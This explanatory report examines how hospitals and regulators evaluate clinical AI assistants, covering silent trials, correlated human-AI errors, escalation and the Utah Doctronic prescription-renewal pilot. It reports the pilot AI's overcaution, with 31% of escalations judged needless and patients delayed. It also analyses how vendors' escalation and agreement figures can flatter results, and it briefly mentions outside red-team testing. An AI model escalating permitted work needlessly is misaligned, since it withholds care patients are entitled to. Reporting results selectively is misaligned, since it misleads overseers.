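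The same product can look and work differently in two hospitals, because each hospital's record software limits what the vendor can display and how clinicians can edit the draft. Biro and colleagues offer this as a way to think about the problem and present no new data. In Taylor's pilot, the amount of editing varied widely between specialties that used the same software.

The accuracy of the final note depends heavily on the clinician's editing. Human review removed nearly 88% of clinically significant errors, by the figures in *For the record*. If clinicians in a busier clinic removed only half as many, the final error rate would be about 36% instead of 7.8%, with the same software.

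The Digital Medicine Society reports that ambient tools cut documentation time by 31% to 47% in pilots, but clinicians now also have to check the drafts. If a hospital fills all the saved time with extra appointments, it may lose the careful checking that made the pilot's notes acceptable.

### Evaluating an assistant locally

A hospital can learn most of what it needs to know by running a silent trial on its own cases, having local experts review the results, closely supervising the first clinical use, and then comparing its results with the original site's.

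#### A silent trial on local cases

The silent trial measures the AI's error rate at the hospital, so it should use the same records, equipment and software settings that the hospital will use afterwards.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used data from three hospitals in the Boston area where Epic's new sepsis model was running silently, without local tuning. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the result depended on what they counted:

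| | One score per hospital stay | Every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were right | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The first method uses only the highest relevant score from each stay, but clinicians receive alerts throughout the stay. A hospital that used this method alone would expect far fewer false alarms than its clinicians would see.

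Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to keep the number manageable, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that muting after early false alarms blocked later alerts that would have been correct. The study is a preprint about one regional hospital system, but a hospital that plans to mute alerts should still include the muting in its silent trial.

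#### Local reviewers

The reviewers need to know the local guidelines and which drugs and tests the hospital can offer. They should also be independent of the team introducing the assistant. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same network in 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%).

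If 7.8% of the cases in Penda's audit had also contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none would have been less than 1 in 1,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The cases may have differed because the audit took place early in the rollout, but the two groups of reviewers may also have had different ideas of what counts as harmful. A new hospital can check for this by having its reviewers also rate some cases from the original site. Otherwise, stricter reviewers could make the AI look worse than it did at the original site.

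The safety study by Agweyu and colleagues also recorded separately how clinicians responded to the AI's recommendations. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, so clinicians kept out at most 48, or 42%. They may have caught fewer, since leaving out harmful advice doesn't always mean choosing the right treatment.

#### A supervised start

Once clinicians can see the output, the hospital should begin with prior review of every case and have someone observe the reviews. Some problems appear only at this stage. Penda observed clinicians at work and found that AI Consult had become too slow when many people used it at once. Its engineers then brought the average response time below three seconds.

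In Penda's first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing. Red alerts weren't reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A silent trial would have counted those alerts as successes.

#### Comparing the two sites

The hospital can then compare its figures with the original site's, using *e* from its silent trial and *c* and *v* from its supervised start. Detecting large changes takes few cases. If the original rates are well established, about 150 cases give the hospital a good chance of detecting a rise in the AI error rate from 5% to 12%. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50% takes about 25 AI errors, or about 200 cases if the AI errs in 12% of them. A fall from 80% to 70% would take about 140 errors and well over 1,000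 cases, so a test with planted errors may be more practical.

Vendors often publish only the combined score from the original site, so the hospital may have to ask for the separate rates. In the invented example, the new hospital could cut its final error rate from 6.9% to 3.5% by restoring the AI's original accuracy, perhaps by correcting an image format or adding local guidelines to the AI's instructions. Restoring the original catch rate, for example with more senior reviewers or more time per case, would cut it to 3.3%. The hospital would have to do both to get back to 2.0%.

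## How results change with unfamiliar cases

A clinic's error rate can rise without any change in the assistant or the clinicians, if more of its patients have problems that both handle badly. Suppose a clinic divides its cases into familiar ones, such as sore throats and routine renewals, and unfamiliar ones, such as rare diseases. With invented rates, the formula for the final error rate gives:

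| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate, *e* | 5% | 25% |
| Catch rate, *c* | 80% | 40% |
| Wrongful override rate, *v* | 1% | 5% |
| Final error rate | 1.95% | 18.75% |

If 10% of the cases are unfamiliar, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1.95% + 0.1 × 18.75%, or 3.6%, and the unfamiliar cases account for just over half of the errors. If 40% are unfamiliar, the overall error rate is 8.7%.

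The averages behind the final rate also change. When the share of unfamiliar cases rises from 10% to 40%, the AI's overall error rate rises from 7% to 13% and the overall catch rate falls from 66% to 49%. A hospital that tracked only these averages might conclude that its clinicians had become careless, even though they review each kind of case exactly as before.

A hospital can correct for this by weighting the error rate for each kind of case by its own case mix. To do so, it needs separate rates from the original study. The weighting can't correct for differences in equipment or staff between sites, and it assumes that one hospital's unfamiliar cases are about as hard as another's, which is doubtful for such a broad group.

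### When the AI and the clinician fail on the same cases

Multiplying the AI's average error rate by the clinicians' average miss rate understates the risk when both rates are higher on the same cases. Suppose the clinic with 40% unfamiliar cases plants errors evenly across its caseload and finds that clinicians catch 64% of them. If the AI makes errors in 13% of cases, multiplying the averages predicts uncaught errors in 13% × 36%, or 4.7%, of cases. The true figure is 6.6%, because the AI's real errors are concentrated in the unfamiliar cases, where clinicians catch a smaller share of them.

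*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Some inputs are harder for everyone, and presumably some patients are too.

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap before adopting an assistant. Clinicians first record their own decisions, then the AI handles the same cases, and evaluators score both against a reference standard. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

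| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 84.5% | 8.0% |
| AI wrong | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% we would expect if their errors were unrelated. The clinician is therefore wrong in 20% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, so even without any automation bias, the clinician could hardly catch more than 80% of the AI's errors.

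Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting an AI if it and the clinician are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. This threshold seems impractical, because they calculate that an AI whose errors are unrelated to the clinician's would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The ratio can also penalise a good assistant. If an AI errs in only 1% of cases and the clinician is wrong in half of those, shared errors are more than five times the expected rate but occur in only 0.5% of cases, a third of the figure in the table. Limiting the share of cases in which both are wrong would make more sense.

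Nobody seems to have published such a table for a hospital's own cases, but there is some indirect evidence. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. Outside medicine, *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how people and four AI models judged whether images were synthetic. Correctness on the same images correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models and at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. A clinician is therefore probably a more independent check than a second AI, but not a fully independent one.

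#### Rare diseases

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior endocrinologists diagnosed 82 cases of hormone disorders that were hard for everyone. They then saw the answers of PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature, and could revise their own.

PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. After the revisions, no specialist was right in more than three of those 35. Junior specialists working alone were right in about 35% of all cases, so if their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right in about 12 of the 35. Deference to PULSE may explain part of the shortfall, but Huang and colleagues report that the specialists rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. This suggests they seldom had the right answer in those cases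 to begin with.

The junior specialists did worse as diseases became rarer, and were right in only 25.6% of cases involving diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people. With each step in rarity, the odds of a correct answer fell by an estimated 31% for the specialists and 22% for PULSE. Huang and colleagues describe PULSE's accuracy as stable, and only the specialists' decline was statistically significant. But the specialists' estimate pools the answers of several people, while PULSE answered each case once, so PULSE may well get worse almost as fast as they do.

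With PULSE's help, all five specialists scored between 47% and 50% on the rarest diseases, although their unaided scores had varied widely. The supervised score for those diseases therefore depended mostly on the AI, as we'd expect when supervisors can't judge its answers.

A case that is unfamiliar to the clinician may still be covered by the AI's training data, which describes far more rare diseases than any one person has seen. But PULSE repeatedly made the mistake of favoring rare or alarming explanations over ordinary ones. For example, it could mistake high calcium caused by long immobility for a sign of cancer. A supervisor who knows this can check the ordinary explanation first.

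In laboratory search tasks, people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Clinicians who review an assistant that is almost always right may miss its errors in the same way, which is another reason to keep planted errors rare. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, a physician at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, doubted that anyone could ensure review never becomes a formality.

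### Passing difficult cases to a clinician

One defence is to have the assistant escalate uncertain cases, usually those where its stated confidence is below a set threshold.

Suppose an AI would err in 70 of 1,000 cases. Nobody checks the cases it keeps, and the clinicians who decide the escalated ones from scratch err in 10% of them:

| Cases escalated | AI errors in the cases it keeps | Error rate in the cases it keeps | Clinician errors | Total errors |
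|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 7.0% | 0 | 70 |
| 100 | 35 | 3.9% | 10 | 45 |
| 300 | 15 | 2.1% | 30 | 45 |
| 600 | 3 | 0.8% | 60 | 63 |

The error rate in the cases the AI keeps falls at every step, but the total stops falling after the first 100 escalations and later rises. Escalating a case reduces errors only if the AI is more likely than the clinician to get it wrong. The AI would have got 10% of the next 200 cases wrong, the same rate as the clinicians, so escalating them adds work without reducing errors. A vendor that reports only the third column can make every increase in escalation look like an improvement.

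This defence also weakens when clinicians and the AI fail on the same cases. If the first 100 escalated cases are hard for everyone and clinicians err in 25% of them, the total is 60 errors instead of 45. A hospital might do better to send those cases to a specialist.

#### Confident errors

The table relies on the AI's confidence being informative, which it may not be for cases unlike the training data. A classifier trained to tell pneumonia from heart failure has to divide 100% probability between the two, even if the patient has something else. If that patient's scan shares a few features with heart failure, the classifier may give heart failure a 97% probability. Because the training data included no such scans, the classifier never learned to be less certain about them.

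An AI's confidence figures can match its past results and still be too high once unfamiliar cases become more common. Suppose that when an AI reports 95% confidence, it is right in 98% of familiar cases and 68% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of these confident answers concern unfamiliar cases, it is right 95% of the time, which matches its reported confidence. If 40% do, it is right only 86% of the time, and a confidence threshold set for the first caseload allows almost three times the intended error rate.

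A hospital can also select cases for review using rules that don't depend on the model's confidence. Amoei and colleagues suggest reviewing rare, atypical or urgent cases, and cases where the model gives different answers when run again. The first rule works only if someone recognises that a case is atypical, and the second misses errors that the model repeats. The hospital therefore also needs to review a random sample of confident answers to estimate how many are wrong.

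Tests of when language models should decline to answer tend to reward models that identify their own doubtful answers, as in the record audits by Chatrath and colleagues. These tests assume that a clinician will take over. If nobody does, declining to answer can cause harm.

### Harm from what the assistant leaves out

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from both wrong and missing advice. Their benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford, so a generalist found each one hard enough to ask about. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, including tests, drugs and referrals. An AI grader then checked which of these actions each system recommended.

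Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The latest version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before answering. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so an escalated case isn't safe until a clinician deals with it.

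All the models also did worse when physicians changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice, such as an unrelated past illness. So the way someone describes a common disease can make it an unfamiliar case.

These rates do not predict how often patients would be injured. The grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but did not state it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a physician might add without prompting if they noticed it was missing.

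Wu and colleagues also gave 101 US generalists six cases each, with varying access to AI. Those who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but they left out many of its appropriate recommendations and scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 as they used it. This is good evidence that the physicians' errors and GPT-5.4's only partly overlapped. It is less useful as advice on supervision, because adding every recommendation involves no checking by the physician.

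Omissions may also depend on who asks. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented the same cases as questions from a patient and as consultations from a doctor. All five models compared this way gave the doctor more information. A hospital that tests an assistant with questions written by clinicians may therefore underestimate how much it leaves out when talking to patients.

The size of this effect is uncertain because omissions are hard to score. One AI evaluator marked 551 responses as containing harmful omissions, but a second AI judge found no such harm in 477 of them. The second judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so it is the more credible of the two. It still found a statistically significant difference between patients and doctors.

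#### Results at different stages of a case

An assistant may also do worse early in a case, before anyone has collected the facts. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases, one stage at a time. The models first listed possible diagnoses, then chose tests, gave a final diagnosis and planned treatment. Mass General Brigham, whose researchers led the study, reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. At the first stage, the models often failed on more than 80% of questions.

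Those two figures exaggerate the difference between the stages. A list of possible diagnoses counted as a failure if it missed one correct option or included one wrong one, so a list could fail much more easily than a single final diagnosis. On the study's measure of accuracy, which evidently gives partial credit, the gap was about 21 percentage points. Rao and colleagues also turned off the models' optional reasoning settings and used no model newer than late 2025. They didn't test any clinicians, so the study can't show whether physicians would have done better.

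A 21-point gap is still large enough to matter. Many of the trials in earlier sections gave the AI a complete case summary, so their results may not apply to an assistant that is the patient's first contact. Scores on factual questions are even less informative. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a test of prenatal diagnosis, two models scored perfectly on matching questions, but even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician on questions about cases.

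Some of Rao's cases were difficult for every model family, so switching vendors or having one model check another may not help much with cases like these. In NOHARM, though, reviews by a different model improved scores by 2.6 points more than reviews by the same model, so models from different companies seem to catch some of each other's errors.

### Patients a study leaves out

Exclusion criteria can keep unfamiliar cases out of a study. In *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024) tested Dora, which telephones patients about three weeks after cataract surgery. It asks about five symptoms and recommends either discharge or further review. An ophthalmologist listened to each call and made a decision without seeing Dora's recommendation.

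Dora flagged 94% of the patients that the ophthalmologists wanted to review, and recommended discharge for 86% of those they would have discharged. These figures come from 202 of the 1,426 patients that the researchers assessed:

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Assessed for the study | 1,426 |
| Suitable for inclusion | 767 |
| Recruited | 225 |
| Analysed | 202 |
| Completed the call without human help | 195 |

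Most of the 659 unsuitable patients either had another significant eye condition or would already have seen a clinician before the call. Of the 767 suitable patients, 69 didn't take part because of hearing, language or cognitive problems or because they had no phone of their own. An automated phone call would probably work worst for these 69. Dora completed 96.5% of the calls in the analysis, but that excludes 12 recruits who never picked up. Counting them as failures lowers the rate to 91%.

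The study is still informative about the low-risk patients it tested, and it was reasonable to start with them. But a hospital that called everyone after cataract surgery would have a different case mix, and the study can't provide error rates for the groups it left out. *Virtual follow-up after cataract surgery*, a systematic review, raises the same concern about telephone follow-up in general, since most participants had a low risk of complications.

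#### Problems that Dora and the ophthalmologist both missed

Of the 117 patients whom Dora recommended for discharge, 11 later had an unexpected change in their care, such as new eye drops or an extra appointment. The ophthalmologists on the line had also recommended discharge for all 11. They had wanted to review four other patients whom Dora would have discharged, but none of the four turned out to need it, so on this evidence their supervision didn't prevent any missed problems.

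Automation bias can't explain this, because the ophthalmologists didn't know what Dora had decided. But they heard the same answers Dora did, and neither they nor Dora could examine the eye. Some of the 11 problems may also have begun after the call, so nobody could have caught them. Eleven cases are too few to show that supervision is useless, but they suggest that a second opinion based on the same phone call adds little. The ophthalmologists' decisions were also the reference standard for the 94% and 86%, so errors they shared with Dora counted as correct. Both ophthalmologists were affiliated with Ufonia, the company that makes Dora.

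Dora's caution also limits how much work it saves, because it left about two in five patients for a clinician. A Dutch version of Dora correctly cleared only 41.4% of patients one week after surgery, according to *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*.

Ufonia's system may soon reach some of the patients the 2024 study left out. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes a planned trial in several languages. A language model will replace the current rule-based system for conversation, but fixed rules will still decide whether the patient passes. The trial will need to measure accuracy again because the patients and the conversational software will both be different.

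### What it means to see no harm

Even a study with no exclusions will include few instances of a rare harm, and often none. If the harm occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n***

| Cases without the harm | Rate could be as high as |
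|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

These bounds matter most when a hospital expands from a small study to a large service. Optician's *AI tool frees up clinicians’ time* reports that Dora made more than 12,000 calls in a year. If none of the 202 patients in the study had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 175 patients in 12,000.

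Penda Health's audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice, which gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the rate of harmful advice. This is well below the 7.8% that another panel found. The bound accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for harms the reviewers missed. If reviewers notice only half of the harms, the bound doubles.

The upper bound on the rate of harm also applies only to cases like the ones in the sample. If 10% of 1,000 cases without harm were unfamiliar, the bound is 0.3% for the whole caseload but 3.0% for the unfamiliar cases, because there were only 100 of them. To lower the second bound to 1.2%, the hospital would need 250 unfamiliar cases without harm. It could collect them from about 2,500 consecutive patients, or select unfamiliar cases deliberately and report their results separately.

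## The Utah prescription renewal pilot

Utah is testing with real patients whether an AI assistant can move from having its decisions reviewed before they take effect to having them reviewed afterward. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that Doctronic's AI would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Most of the published evidence for relaxing the review consists of agreement rates.

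State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so Doctronic needed an exemption. It got one through Utah's "regulatory sandbox", which lets the state waive particular rules for a limited time. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state agreed not to discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, but patients keep their right to sue.

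### From request to pharmacy

A patient creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, then looks up the patient in Surescripts, a US network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

Otherwise, the AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects, new symptoms or other changes in their health. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and any lab tests that are due. It then applies clinical guidelines and either proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer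 it to a Doctronic physician.

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The doctor who originally prescribed the drug gets no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their own doctor, although the renewal appears in Surescripts.

#### The permitted drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy pills to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injectables. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) wrote in a 6 May memo that the list also leaves out short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

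The last exclusion can't be complete, because the list includes four drugs for which the same memo recommends lab tests. The memo recommends that patients have current laboratory results on file before the AI renews the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also proposes a physician visit about 90 days after the first fill of these drugs, tighter rules for steroids such as prednisone, and the removal of flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

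### When a physician checks

Schedule B, part 3C of the agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Two press accounts differ from the signed plan. Becker's Hospital Review describes prior review of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, followed directly by autonomous renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in phase two, or about 100 of the 1,000 patients. Under the signed plan, physicians check all 1,000, and a trade summary by Healthesystems gives the same rule. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing.

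Part 3C lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often the AI approves a renewal and how often physicians agree, but sets no passing thresholds. The state says only that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two. It set stricter terms for Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs an agreement rate above 98% for its first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. A numerical threshold makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the results, but agreement isn't accuracy, so a company could also meet the threshold by using reviewers who object less.

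### The first five months

The state published the first five months of results in May 2026. The AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those proposals. It escalated the other 28%. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out as:

| | Physician agreed | Physician did not agree |
|---|---|---|
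| AI proposed renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI escalated | 19 | 9 |

So physicians agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions. More of the disagreements were about excessive caution than about renewals.

Neither Fierce Healthcare, which calls the sample small, nor *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's undated slides for the Medical Licensing Board, gives the number of cases. Under the phase rules, phase one covers 250 patients. It hadn't ended after seven months, so the first five months probably covered fewer than 250, though some patients renewed several drugs. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would run from about 86% to 94% with 250 requests, and from about 82% to 96% with 100.

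Doctronic had promised better results in its proposal to the state, citing its own study of 500 urgent care visits. In that study, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The study tested a different task, so it provides little evidence about renewals.

The reviewers in the pilot were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if they agree with the AI, since high agreement is how it gets to phase two. This doesn't mean the reviewers were dishonest. But nothing published shows how often they would have caught a wrong renewal. Planting a few errors could have tested this safely while every renewal still needed approval.

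#### If the AI becomes less cautious

The state's slides describe the AI's overcaution as good. It is probably good for safety, but about 9 in 100 patients had to wait for a physician who then saw no need for the delay. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

Having the AI approve more renewals would weaken the evidence from phase one. The extra approvals would come from cases it now escalates, and physicians thought most of those escalations were right. Unless the new version can tell the needless escalations from the others, its agreement rate on renewals will fall. Results from the cautious version wouldn't show by how much, so the company would need to repeat prior review with the new settings.

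### How 91% became 97%

The published results also include a higher figure of 97%, the share of cases in which either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's account indicates that the second physician read only the cases in which the first had asked for more information instead of approving, so the 91% that the first physician approved were not reviewed again.

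Under this rule, a second reading can turn an objection into an approval but never the reverse, so it can only raise the figure. It also raises weak results the most. If the first physician had accepted only 70% of the proposals and the second had accepted two-thirds of the rest, the same share as in this pilot, the reported figure would have been 90%.

We can estimate what would happen if both physicians had to agree. Of 100 proposed renewals, the first physician accepted 91 and objected to 9, and the second accepted 6 of those 9. Suppose the second physician had read all 100 and, like the first, accepted 91 in total:

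| | Second physician accepts | Second physician objects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 85 | 6 |
| First physician objects | 6 | 3 |

The bottom row follows from the published figures, and the top row from the assumption that the two are equally strict. The same 100 proposals then give three different results:

- either physician accepts: 97%
- the first physician accepts: 91%
- both physicians accept: 85%

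A stricter second reader would lower the last figure further. Even the most lenient one couldn't raise it above 91%.

Requiring two approvals isn't automatically fairer, because some of the objections that lower the AI's figure may have been needless. But a state deciding whether to remove prior review should want to know how many of the accepted renewals another physician would have questioned. It could find out by giving a random sample to a second physician who doesn't know what the first decided.

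#### Agreeing as often as physicians agree with each other

According to the slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This fits the table above, where the two physicians agree in 88 of 100 cases and the first physician agrees with the AI 91% of the time.

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because two physicians who each accepted 91% of proposals at random would agree in about 84% of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 88% agreement is only about 0.27, roughly as low as among the physicians who rated the Nairobi visits. The state's claim could therefore mean that the AI judges renewals as well as a physician does, or equally that most renewals are easy and physicians rarely agree about which ones aren't.

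### What the reviewers could see

The physicians whose judgments produced the 97% figure used the information the AI had gathered to decide whether renewal was appropriate. If the AI didn't learn something important, they might not have known it either. The ophthalmologists who listened to Dora's calls to patients after cataract surgery had the same problem.

The AI office's memo describes what a dispensing record can leave out compared with a full health record:

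- recent blood tests and blood pressure readings
- diagnoses the patient doesn't mention, such as kidney disease or bipolar disorder
- reactions to a drug after a single dose
- notes from a recent visit or hospital stay

For example, a specialist may have stopped a drug last week while the dispensing record still shows an active prescription. If the patient misunderstood and asks for more, the AI may propose a renewal and the reviewer may approve it, and the case would count as agreement.

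This also affects how to read the 9% of proposals for which the first physician asked for more information instead of approving. When a second physician decided that the existing information was enough, nobody learned whether the requested information would have changed the decision.

In the state's defence, clinicians often approve ordinary renewals with little information too. According to the memo, covering clinicians approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Incomplete records are a weaker objection to Doctronic if the alternative is a hurried clinician. But the memo acknowledges that a full record is most useful for long-term conditions, which are what the pilot treats. The agreement also doesn't require a comparison group of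 patients who renew in the usual way, so the pilot can't show whether Doctronic is safer than usual renewal.

The office considered requiring Doctronic either to retrieve each patient's record or to arrange a free telehealth visit. It rejected this requirement because some people with no regular doctor would be shut out, and by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of the two options and note why any decline. If enough patients share their records, physicians could judge the same renewals with and without the records, and the state would learn how often the missing information matters.

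### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that a refill isn't a clerical task, because the prescriber has to check for side effects and new interactions, adjust the dose and decide whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

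The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI assesses the points the board had raised. They considered the pilot to already meet the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill, and they invited the board to examine agreement and escalation rates as the data came in.

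This is a reasonable answer for phase one, provided the reviewers are attentive. It is a weaker answer for the later phases, for which the state relies on phase one's results. If the next 1,000 patients each make one request and the rates stay the same, the AI would issue about 720 renewals on its own authority. A physician would then question about 65 of them, and a second physician would share the doubt in about 22 of those cases. By then, the patient may already have collected the drug.

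Other groups shared the board's concerns. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejected the idea that renewals are a low-risk task for automation. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of the drugs low risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to many others.

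#### The safety record

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Even seeing no serious harm in 250 patients would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. The office also depends on Doctronic and the public to report problems, and a patient's own doctor may not know that an AI renewed the drug.

Doctronic used a published scale to rate the cases in which its physicians and the AI disagreed, and found none worse than "minor-to-moderate" risk. This is mildly reassuring, but the ratings leave out any cases in which the AI and the reviewer made the same mistake. Nobody would stop those renewals under later review either.

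The state also has a report from outside testers, who tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses when someone deliberately misuses it. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because Doctronic will measure most of them in later phases.

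The dispute changed the pilot. The state and the board formed a joint working group, and the AI office began an independent evaluation, though the slides include no results from it. In its May memo, the office also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied malpractice liability, and to exempt pilot renewals from a damages cap of $200 or six months of fees. Doctronic had publicised its malpractice insurance when the pilot began.

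### The autumn 2026 expansion

Doctronic was still in phase one in October 2026, when Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described physicians approving every proposal. The agreement's first 12 months, counted from the signatures, ended late that month, so the pilot needed the extension to continue.

The state didn't wait for Doctronic to finish before approving others. On 5 October it announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises:

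- **August AI** will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults.
- **Expect Fitness** will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review at first.
- **Nolla Health** will prescribe treatment for mild to moderate acne, including for patients who have never had the drug before.

August AI's pilot is the closest to Doctronic's and suggests the state has learned from the dispute. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the pilot starts with about 148 drugs, lower-risk ones first, and that its terms include better access to health records, clearer liability and third-party evaluation. The state also announced a network of outside evaluators. August AI and Expect Fitness need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

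Nolla's AI chooses a treatment from a face scan and the patient's medical history. This is a larger decision than Doctronic's AI makes, but the drugs are much safer. Nolla's AI can prescribe only eight creams and other skin products. HealthDay reports that prescriptions will be reviewed before they are issued for the first 100 patients and weekly afterward for the next 400, followed by monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. Because Nolla met with the licensing board before it was approved, a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

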